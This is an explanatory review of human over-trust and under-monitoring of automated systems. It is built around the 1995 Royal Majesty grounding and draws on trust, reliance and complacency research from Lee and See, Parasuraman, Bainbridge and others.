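# Over-trust and under-checking of automated systems: why people pass over the signals a system gives them

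## Trust, reliance and checking: the basic ideas and one shipwreck

Over-trust in automation means believing that an automatic system can do more than it can, or assuming that it is working normally when it has failed. It often goes with under-checking, in which the person in charge stops comparing the system's output with other evidence and passes over the lights, codes and warnings that would have revealed the fault. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have described both in pilots, ships' officers, clinicians and drivers, and more recently in people who use AI assistants. They have also described the opposite error, in which people reject a system that would have done better than they did. The grounding of a cruise ship in 1995 illustrates most of the basic ideas.

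### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The passenger ship Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston just after noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The officers on watch had believed they were in the shipping lanes, about 17 miles away. The fullest account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

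The ship's autopilot held a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. By 12:52, less than an hour into the voyage, the antenna cable had separated from its connector enough to interrupt the satellite signal. The signal returned briefly, then was lost for good at about 13:12. As the cruise line had configured it to do, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point using speed and compass heading. The autopilot steered by these estimates, so it no longer corrected for wind, current or sea, which slowly pushed the ship west-southwest.

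The receiver gave several feedback signals, or indicators, which are the displays, sounds and messages that report a system's own state. It chirped like a wristwatch alarm for one second. For the rest of the voyage its small screen showed the letters SOL, meaning that it had no valid satellite solution, and DR, for dead reckoning. It also flagged its outgoing data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read the flag. The receiver had a switch for a louder external alarm, but the installer had connected nothing to it. The receiver stood in the chart room, behind the console where the watch officer sat. The NTSB judged that these signals were not salient enough. Salience is how strongly a signal draws attention by its motion, brightness or sound. Every watch officer testified that he had not seen the letters on the voyage, though all of them knew what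 the letters meant.

A second safeguard also failed. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. The alarm had usually gone off when reception broke up before, and the investigators thought the officers had come to depend on it. But once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log, the two estimates agreed almost exactly, so the alarm did not sound.

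The officers had plenty of other evidence on the last evening that the ship was off course. At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes. Glare on the water kept him from confirming it by eye, but he told the master that the ship had passed the buoy. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from the entrance buoy. At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light to the second officer, who had taken over the watch. Soon afterwards both lookouts reported high red lights to port. Those lights were on Nantucket, and ships in the lanes do not normally see them. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes, yet he told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the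 radar did not reflect the buoy". A few minutes before the grounding a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer acknowledged that report too. The depth alarm could have warned him perhaps 40 minutes before the ship struck, but it was set to zero, the setting for harbour.

Two fishing boats had noticed the liner in waters that liners do not use, and one of them radioed it. The second officer did not respond, which the NTSB thought reasonable because the call was unhurried and addressed to a position 17 miles from where he thought he was.

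Accounts differ on how long the error lasted. The NTSB gives more than 34 hours, but that is the length of the whole voyage, and the grounding came about 33 and a half hours after the first loss of signal. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, gives 24 hours, although it cites the NTSB. The NTSB's timeline is more reliable. Its finding of probable cause names the watch officers' over-reliance and the second officer's failure to act on the cues, but also the cruise line's failure to train its officers and the deficient design of the bridge system and its procedures.

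### Trust, reliance and checking

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour: the person lets the system act, or acts on its output. Lee and See take this distinction from a model by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. A person may also have to rely on a system they trust little, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

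A questionnaire about trust does not measure whether people accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that had measured this objectively in people taking advice from AI, and there was no agreed method across them. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so the results may not carry over to people with long experience of a system.

Checking, or verification, is comparing a system's output or state with independent evidence or with what one expected. Independence matters a great deal, as the case of the Royal Majesty shows. The ship's master required his officers to plot its position on a paper chart every hour, and they did, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. Each plotted point agreed with the electronic map because both relied on the same faulty source, so when the master inspected the chart he saw a ship on course. The position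 alarm had the same defect because the positions it compared also shared a source. Both comparisons were made at regular intervals, but neither could have revealed the error.

The officers could have checked the ship's position with Loran-C, a radio navigation system that works from land stations and that showed the true position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found the two about a mile apart. His account is hard to reconcile with the ship's position, which must by then have been more than ten miles off its track, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The officers could have cross-checked while still relying on the autopilot, at least until the first comparison with Loran-C showed the discrepancy.

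Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is over-trust, and Lee and See call trust that falls short of it distrust. They add that trust can be more or less specific. A person whose trust has high functional specificity trusts each function and mode of a system according to what that function or mode can do. (A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system will behave, and the system itself often changes it.) The officers of the Royal Majesty had about three years of good experience with GPS on the ship, which justified confidence in positions from satellites but not the same confidence in a day and a half of dead reckoning. The receiver displayed both kinds of coordinates in characters of the same size and format, and the officers trusted the dead-reckoning positions as they had trusted the satellite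 ones.

### Misuse, disuse and the errors that follow

The standard terms for problems with reliance on automation come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who remain. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, still starts from these terms.

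Lee and See's example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. They write that people misuse automation when they inadvertently violate critical assumptions. On the Royal Majesty, the critical assumption was that the coordinates came from satellites, and nobody on the bridge knew that this was no longer true. The design was arguably also an example of abuse, because it left the watch officer to monitor a system whose key indicator was in another room.

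A person who misuses an automated system can make two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert. The ship's officers made one that lasted from the first afternoon until the grounding, because the position alarm stayed silent. A commission error is acting on a wrong alert or recommendation. The chief officer came close to a pure case when he relied on the electronic map to identify a buoy on his radar. Automation bias, which can lead to both kinds of error, is using an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. The NTSB wrote that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display".

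Finally, complacency means monitoring an automated system less than some standard of adequate monitoring requires. The definition is only as good as the standard, and without one, calling a crew complacent after an accident means only that it missed something. The cruise line's written rules required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but did not specify how or require them to compare GPS with Loran-C. The investigators judged the crew by an older norm of seamanship, that a navigator uses at least two independent sources, and by that norm the crew was complacent.

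### Two ways of relying on one's own judgement

The second officer's own explanation suggests that his mistake involved trusting his own judgement as well as the machine. He firmly believed that the system was tracking satellites and holding the ship to its course, and he used that belief to explain away a missing buoy. He came to over-trust the system because he relied on his own picture of it and did not look at the indicator that would have corrected that picture.

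"Relying on one's own judgement" more often means trusting one's own skill over the system's, which leads to disuse. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list this among the causes of under-reliance because people may overestimate their own abilities and ignore accurate recommendations. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also treats people's illusions of their own competence as an obstacle to appropriate reliance on AI.

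The two can occur in the same person, and they call for different remedies. A user who overrates his own skill needs evidence of how well the system performs. More of that evidence would not have helped the second officer, who already thought highly of GPS and needed to know what the receiver was doing that night.

### Two rates

Over-reliance and under-reliance in the strict sense are behaviours, accepting a system's output when it is wrong and rejecting it when it is right. Each has a simple rate:

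- over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose a system gives 100 outputs, of which 80 are right. A user accepts 79 of the right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Over-reliance is 16/20, or 80%, and under-reliance is 1/80, or 1.25%. The user correctly accepts or rejects 83 of the 100 outputs, only three more than if they had accepted everything unread.

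Both rates are necessary because a user can score perfectly on either one without checking anything. Rejecting every output gives an over-reliance rate of zero, and accepting every output gives an under-reliance rate of zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* similarly concludes that tests of skill with AI have to measure both catching errors and leaving correct output alone. The number of errors that get through also depends on how often the system is wrong. At 80% over-reliance, a user would accept 160 errors in every 1,000 outputs from the system in the example, but only 8 from a system that is wrong 1% of the time.

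Some researchers count over-reliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records the user's answer before the AI's advice appears, and counts over-reliance only when the user started with the right answer, received wrong advice and switched. A user who was already wrong and accepts wrong advice does not count as over-relying. If the user in the example had started with the right answer on 10 of the 20 wrong outputs and abandoned it on 6 of those, the strict rate would be 60%, compared with 80% under the simple count. The strict count isolates the harm done by the advice, but it needs a first answer from the user, and people outside the laboratory seldom write one down before they consult a system.

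Published percentages are therefore hard to compare without their denominators. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, the teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had begun with the right answer. The cases behind the 1.7% figure appear to include some where the AI was also right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. That rate rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

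## How trust forms, and how it competes with self-confidence

Whether people accept a system's output depends partly on how much they trust the system, and their trust changes as they watch it work. Lee and See gave the most influential account of how this happens, combining a large literature on trust between people with a smaller number of experiments on trust in machines. The experimenters had also found that confidence in their own skill makes people less likely to accept a system's output.

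### Where trust comes from

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that support trust. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the present situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. The officers of the Royal Majesty had good information about performance but did not know that the receiver was no longer using satellites, which is a piece of process information.

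People also infer one kind of information from another. An operator who sees good results may conclude that the mechanism is sound, and one who understands the mechanism can predict results before seeing them. The first inference is riskier because a poor mechanism can give good results for a long time in easy conditions. Trust that rests on several kinds of information tends to be stable. An operator who knows only that a controller has worked well so far has no other reason to trust it when it fails.

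In 1987 Bonnie Muir predicted that trust in a machine would grow in the same order as trust between partners, based first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. In 1996 she and Neville Moray published experiments on a simulated process plant in which faith mattered early and predictability later. Lee and See attribute this to the operators having read a description of what the automation was for but hardly seen it run. On this view, trust follows whatever information is available rather than fixed stages. Later attempts to repeat the experiment found that dependability best predicted trust at the start, which is one more reason to doubt a fixed order.

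People can process the same information about a system in different ways. They can process it analytically, by reasoning from evidence, for instance by estimating how often a device fails. Lee and See doubt that trust usually develops this way, because even experts seldom make such calculations consciously. People can also process it analogically, by putting the system in a category, such as certified instruments or products that colleagues recommend, and trusting it accordingly. Gossip affects trust in this second way. In an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995), false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect.

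The third route is affective, through what people feel when a system confirms or breaks their expectations. Lee and See quote a boiler operator whose plant had moved him to a computer screen, and who missed judging the fire by its colour and the boiler by its sound. "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells," he said. Lee and See think that feeling influences reasoning about trust more than reasoning influences feeling. Their evidence is indirect. In a gambling task, healthy people showed a skin response before risky choices and began to avoid those choices before they could say the choices were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but made much worse choices. Similar feelings plausibly steer people toward or away from a machine, but the gambling task did not involve relying on one.

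### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust can fail to match a system's capability in more than one way. Suppose a navigation system has three functions, and two users estimate how often each gives a right answer. (Trust is an attitude and not a probability, so the estimates are only a stand-in for it.)

| Function | Right in fact | Anna's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 90% | 76% | 100% |
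| Arrival time | 75% | 75% | 85% |
| Fuel use | 60% | 74% | 70% |

Anna's estimates average 75%, which is the true average, so her trust in the system as a whole is well calibrated. But she has poor resolution, which is Lee and See's term for how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. The functions vary in capability by 30 points, but her trust in them varies by only 2, so she over-trusts the fuel estimate by 14 points and distrusts the position by the same amount. She needs to learn which functions are better than others. Ben has perfect resolution, since his estimates also span 30 points, but he over-trusts every function by 10 points and needs to lower all his estimates.

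Someone with low functional specificity would have given one figure for the whole system. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from one moment to the next. If the position function lost its satellite signal and fell to 50%, and Ben kept trusting it as before, his error would grow from 10 points to 50. Even if years of use had made his trust well calibrated on average, that would not prevent this error.

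### Why people who do not use a system learn little about it

In Lee and See's model, trust and reliance affect each other. A person's intention to rely on a system depends on their trust in it, their workload, the perceived risk, the effort of engaging the system and their self-confidence. If circumstances allow, the person relies on the system, sees what happens, and trusts it more or less as a result.

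The loop breaks when a person does not use the system, because they then get little evidence about it. How much they get depends on the kind of automation. An aid that highlights possible targets on a display still shows its suggestions to a user who ignores them, so the user can compare them with the raw data. But an operator who has switched a pump to manual control cannot see how well the automatic controller would have run it. Lee and See suggest that this lack of evidence is one reason trust does not fully recover after a controller's reliability improves.

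It also means that small initial differences in trust can grow. Two operators may start with nearly the same trust, one just above the level needed to switch the automation on and the other just below it. The first sees the automation work and trusts it more, while the second runs the plant by hand and may come to trust the automation less. Lee and See think this may explain the large differences between individuals in many experiments, and why operators tend to settle into fully automatic or fully manual control.

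People may watch a system less often when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults that they do not notice. Operators who distrust a system and switch it off also get little evidence about it, so neither group is likely to find out if its opinion of the system is wrong.

### Trust minus self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray studied these changes in a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice, in experiments published in 1992 and 1994. Operators could run parts of the plant manually or leave them to automatic controllers, and the experimenters introduced faults. Trust fell gradually after a fault and took time to recover. When a fault was permanent, trust kept falling until the operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. Operators usually lost trust only in the faulty controller and went on trusting similar controllers that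 worked independently. Muir and Moray found the same in their plant. They also found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance.

Lee and See describe the change over time as a first-order process, in which trust moves toward the level that current performance supports, and moves faster the further it has to go:

rate of change of trust = (supported level − current trust) ÷ τ

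Here τ is the time constant. If τ is ten minutes and performance suddenly drops, trust covers about 63% of the distance to its new level in ten minutes and about 86% in twenty. A long time constant corresponds to low temporal specificity. The equation assumes that the operator notices the drop, and the officers of the Royal Majesty did not. By itself, the equation predicts that trust will recover completely once performance does, so the incomplete recovery that Lee and Moray observed needs another explanation, such as the operators' switch to manual control.

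For reliance, the 1994 model adds self-confidence. In simplified form it is:

automatic control now = φ × automatic control before + a × (trust − self-confidence) + b

Automatic control is the percentage of time the operator uses it. The term φ is inertia, the tendency to go on as before, and b is the operator's standing preference for one kind of control. The full model also has a term for random variation. In an invented example, φ = 0.6, a = 5 and b = 20, and trust and self-confidence are rated from 0 to 10. An operator with trust of 7 and self-confidence of 5 settles at 75% automatic control. If a fault cuts trust to 3 and it stays there, use falls to 55% in the next period, then to 43%, then to about 36%, and eventually to 25%. Raising self-confidence from 5 to 9 while trust stays at 7 would have the same effect, because only the difference between the two enters the equation.

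Lee and See report that the time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. These high figures do not measure the influence of trust alone, because the model also includes what the operator did in the previous period and which kind of control they generally prefer. A person's recent behaviour often predicts what they will do next.

Other experiments support the role of self-confidence. When a navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it, and relied on it less, than drivers in an unfamiliar one. In an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993), participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system modelled on their own behaviour, even though it performed exactly as well as they did. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found that participants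 managing a simulated warehouse used the automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence low. Making the task harder did not change how much they used the automation, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In a later experiment, in which participants had to detect hostile ships, their use of automation changed with both the difference between their trust and self-confidence and how demanding they felt the task was.

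However, self-confidence is a poor guide to whether a person should take over. Patton cites an experiment in which people's accuracy without help did not correlate with how much they used the automation, and other work in which people overrated their abilities, especially at difficult tasks. Trusting one's own skill over the system's is the second sense of relying on one's own judgement. Experience of manual control may strengthen this tendency, but the evidence conflicts. Moray and colleagues found that operators were more confident in themselves if they did a task by hand before using the automation. That should reduce the difference between trust and self-confidence, but de Vries and colleagues found a smaller difference in people who had started with the automation.

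### What people expect of machines, and what an error does

People often expect a machine to do better than a person before they have any evidence about it. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues had students look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from an automated detector. Students with little experience of the aid thought it trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters explained why it might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the aid was not reliable enough to justify it. Explaining why a system fails can therefore help people accept a reliable system they would otherwise reject, but it can also lead them to rely too much on an unreliable one, because it makes errors seem understandable without reducing their number.

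Researchers call the initial expectation the perfect automation schema. If people believe that a machine either works or is broken, they will treat a single error as much stronger evidence against it than the same error by a colleague, whom they expect to make occasional mistakes. Lee and See also cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids but were more likely to reject them than human aids. However, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent research has produced evidence against the schema.

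The best-known name for the rejection of algorithms comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Participants chose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster, often themselves, would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. One task was to forecast how well business-school applicants would do as students. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts and their results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even though the model was more accurate and many of them had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence faster in the model than in a human who made the same mistake.

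The opposite happened on the Royal Majesty, and the difference probably lies in what people could see. Dietvorst and his colleagues told participants the right answer after each forecast, so participants saw every error the model made. The ship's officers got no such feedback, and they trusted the receiver as much as before even though it was wrong for more than a day. People who expect near-perfect performance can either lose trust in a system or keep trusting it, depending on whether they find out about its errors.

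People can under-use a system without a dramatic loss of trust in it. Patton reports that people use a system more when it is right 80% of the time than when it is right 60% of the time, but often underestimate its reliability. In some experiments they match their rate of use to the system's reliability, which is a poor strategy even though it sounds like good calibration. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy, and the user can't tell which answers are wrong. A user who always agrees is right 80% of the time, while one who agrees with a random 80% of the answers is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

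### Does stated trust predict use?

If trust guides reliance, people who report more trust should rely more. Patton averaged the published correlations between people's questionnaire ratings of trust in automation and their actual use of it or agreement with it, and obtained r = .15, though her discussion gives .13. At r = .15, differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. The individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71. The highest came from a Muir and Moray experiment with six operators, and three of the negative ones came from Lee and Moray's 1992 study with 18.

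So the experiments that did most to establish the importance of trust do not consistently show that people who trust automation more also use it more. This is compatible with the Lee and Moray model, because Patton's correlations compare different people, while the model follows each operator over time. One operator might rate his trust at 8 and use automatic control 40% of the time, and another might rate hers at 5 and use it 70% of the time. Both could still use it less whenever their own trust fell. The correlations also leave out self-confidence, which the model subtracts from trust.

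*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports an experiment that is harder to explain this way. Seventeen military aviators completed four trials of a simulation with several flight tasks at once, and could automate any of the tasks. They rated their general trust in technology beforehand and their trust in this system after each trial. Neither rating predicted how much they used the automation. They were more likely to automate tasks that kept changing, such as tracking, and more likely to follow a prompt to use automation when their workload was high. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of trust, and the experiment did not measure self-confidence. But the participants were professionals doing something close to their work, and most research on trust does not study professionals.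 *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust and found no field studies, and only eight laboratory studies that had explicitly recruited experts.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that varied the automation's reliability and found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. Training or a redesigned display could therefore bring people's stated trust into line with a system's capability but leave much of their behaviour unchanged. For this reason, Patton doubts that better reliance should be the main reason to calibrate trust. She still thinks calibration is worthwhile for the operator's sake, because having to depend on a system one distrusts is stressful and draws attention away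 from other work.

### Does high trust cause poor monitoring?

There is little direct evidence that over-trust makes people miss system failures, although it is the usual explanation. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found no link between people's trust ratings and how they monitored the automation. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tentatively linked higher trust to worse monitoring, but only after pooling their data.

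Patton's review gives an average correlation of −.31 between trust and how much people looked at the automation, which makes looking a better behavioural sign of trust than use is. But the figure is a simple average of three correlations from only two studies, one of 35 people and the other, by Muir and Moray, of six. Weighting the correlations by the number of participants would reduce it to about −.27. Patton left out a fourth correlation, of +.35, from an experiment in which people could ask for more information before they accepted or rejected the system's advice, reasoning that asking takes much more effort than glancing. It does, but asking is also closer to checking, and in that experiment higher trust went with more requests for information.

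Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three of their own experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*. Operators whose trust rested on the system's performance looked at it less often, but trust based on its process or purpose showed no such relation. This fits Lee and See's distinction between the kinds of information behind trust, and suggests that a single overall trust rating may hide the difference. The finding does not establish whether people look less because they trust the system or trust it because they have looked too seldom to see it fail.

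General attitudes to automation are an even worse guide. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave participants a questionnaire meant to identify people prone to complacency. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of the failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using, as some research on trust between people has found.

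People can also monitor automation less without trusting it more. Patton describes two experiments in which people looked less at an automated task as their workload increased. In one their trust stayed the same, and in the other it fell.

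## What happens to monitoring when a system seldom fails

The better an automatic system works, the less its operator has to do except watch it, and people are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, that designers had overlooked this. She wrote that designers may automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they still leave operators the tasks that designers don't know how to automate, and expect them to notice when the machine goes wrong and take over.

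Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, in which people watch for rare signals over long periods. She concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible" and wanted automatic alarms to do it instead. But somebody then has to notice when the alarm system fails, and operators will not monitor it well either if it has worked acceptably for a long time. A traditional way to hold their attention was to make them keep a written log. Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The officers of the Royal Majesty did much the same when they copied GPS coordinates onto a chart every hour.

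Even an attentive operator may miss a developing fault, because an automatic controller can correct for it and keep the readings normal until the fault is beyond control. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

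In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that it would be a mistake to keep operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Constant checking also adds work. In a 1980 study by Ephrath that she cites, performance was worse with a computer aid because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

### Three tasks at once

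Bainbridge argued mostly from industrial experience and vigilance research. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that automation makes people miss its failures. Their 40 participants worked on a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they did three tasks at once: keeping a drifting marker on target with a joystick, managing the fuel, and supervising an automated engine monitor. The automation was supposed to detect engine malfunctions and deal with them, and participants had to notice and respond to any it missed.

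For some participants, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or little more than half. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability caught 33% of the automation's failures, while those with alternating reliability caught 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants had only the engine monitor to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures whether reliability varied or not. The failures were evidently easy to see, and participants in the first experiment missed them because they were busy with other tasks.

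The rarity of failures does not fully explain the result, because the 33% average includes people whose automation missed nearly half of the malfunctions. It also mattered that the automation's reliability was constant, since alternating reliability probably stopped participants from settling into a fixed way of dividing their attention.

It would be wrong to conclude that designers should make systems less consistent. The share of malfunctions that both the automation and the person miss is:

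missed by both = (1 − reliability) × (1 − person's detection rate)

If the 33% detection rate applies to the system with 88% reliability, about 8% of malfunctions (0.12 × 0.67) get past both the automation and the operator. With alternating reliability, which averages about 70%, about 5.4% (0.30 × 0.18) get past both. With a constant 95% reliability, only about 3.4% would, even if operators caught only a third of the system's failures. The operators' poor monitoring would matter most if the few remaining failures were the dangerous ones.

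Parasuraman and colleagues judged complacency by comparison with the group whose automation alternated in reliability. Other researchers compare people who supervise automation with people who do the same task by hand, and call the first group complacent if it detects fewer faults. Neither comparison shows that the participants were unreasonable, since looking at the gauges took time from the other two tasks.

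### An earlier experiment that found little

Four years earlier, Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had looked for the same effect and mostly failed to find it. The US Federal Aviation Administration was planning computer aids that would warn controllers of possible collisions, and its researchers wanted to know whether controllers would stop looking for themselves. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours, with 16 aircraft on two flight paths. Half of them had an aid that announced when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, and the other half had to find these conflicts themselves. The aid missed two conflicts, one about 15 minutes in and the other near the end.

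The aid missed two conflicts in each session. All 20 students in each group caught the first, and 15 aided students and 16 unaided students caught the second. The aid slowed students at first. They took an average of 28.2 seconds to find the first conflict it missed, compared with 14.1 seconds for the unaided group. At the second conflict, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, which were not significantly different. The gap narrowed mainly because the unaided students got slower. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted the opposite pattern, with students depending more on the aid as the session went on.

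The 1993 experiments suggest that the effect was so small because the students had nothing to do except monitor the radar and respond to what they found. Thackray and Touchstone themselves attributed it to motivation. They had told the aided students that the aid would miss a few conflicts and that catching these was an important part of the job, and they knew from earlier studies that students took the simulation seriously. Each conflict also stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, so a student who searched slowly could still find it. Finally, with only 20 people in each group, detection rates of 75% and 80% at the second conflict are compatible with anything from a true drop of about 30 percentage points to an improvement of about 20.

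Their data also count against Bainbridge's half-hour limit, at least in its strict form. Both groups had to watch for aircraft whose altitude had been replaced by three Xs, which happened 12 times in the two hours. They missed none of these and did not become significantly slower at spotting them. But the unaided students became slower at finding aircraft at the same altitude, taking an average of 19.8 seconds in the first hour and 30.4 in the second. Fatigue seems to impair comparisons that take some thought more than noticing a change that is visible at a glance. Still, the students had something to respond to about every three minutes, far more often than most operators meet a fault.

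### When the system fails only once

Real equipment fails much less often than the engine monitor in the 1993 simulation. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) used a similar simulation in which the automation failed only once in a session. Only about half the participants noticed the failure when they also had the other tasks to do. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also found that people monitored a system less well as its reliability increased.

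More recent experiments have come closer to the conditions of a very reliable system. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people supervised three simulated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. Much of this difference probably arose because a false alarm gives the operator something to inspect, whereas a miss gives no reason to look. Eye tracking showed that the people who caught the errors had looked at the central sensor feed longer and more often.

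People's expectations of a system can affect how well they monitor it even before they have seen it fail. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated air traffic control task in which automation found and resolved conflicts between aircraft, and failed once. Participants were told how reliable to expect it to be. More of them caught the failure if it came when they expected low reliability, although the automation had worked perfectly for everyone until then. An honest statement that a system is working under difficult conditions might therefore improve monitoring without any extra failures.

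In the same experiment, automation lowered participants' workload, but they felt less engaged and did no better at the tasks they still did by hand. The attention people withdraw from an automated task does not necessarily go to another task, so the demands of other tasks may not fully explain why people neglect automation.

People may also fail to direct their attention to the parts of a system that need it most. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor three automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. The participants looked at all three about equally. In Lee and See's terms, their attention had low functional specificity. The 70% display was wrong six times as often as the 95% display, so the same amount of looking gave much less protection against its errors.

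### Pilots, controllers and practice

Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found the same weakness in pilots as in students with an imaginary engine. General-aviation pilots qualified to fly by instruments detected fewer engine faults when an automated system monitored the engines than when they did it themselves, even though they had learned where to look and knew what a missed fault could lead to.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The test simulated Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which controllers and pilots would share responsibility for decisions. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had less mental work. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than when they worked without the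 aid. Eye-movement recordings showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less. The raw data was in front of them, but they used it less because the aid was supposed to be examining it for them.

Despite these two findings, the professionals may still have been better off with automation. The aid helped Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers whenever it worked, and whether that benefit outweighs an occasional missed conflict depends on how often the aid fails and how serious the missed conflicts are. But the experiments show that expertise alone does not protect people from this kind of error.

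Ordinary practice does not seem to be enough either. In later experiments by Singh and colleagues, an hour's practice at the simulation did not remove the effect. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects both novices and experts, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and cannot be overcome by simple practice. Someone who practises with a system that works learns how to do the other tasks but also learns that the system works, so they learn something different from what practice at finding its failures would teach.

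Workload still matters after automation fails. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) reports a simulated air traffic control experiment in which 204 students had to take over from failed automation. Accuracy was lower when workload was higher. But the experiment did not reproduce an earlier finding that people who trust automation more respond more slowly when it fails. Other research has also found only weak links between trust ratings and behaviour. These results suggest that an operator's other duties may be a better predictor of how well they cope than their trust in the automation.

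### How people learn not to check

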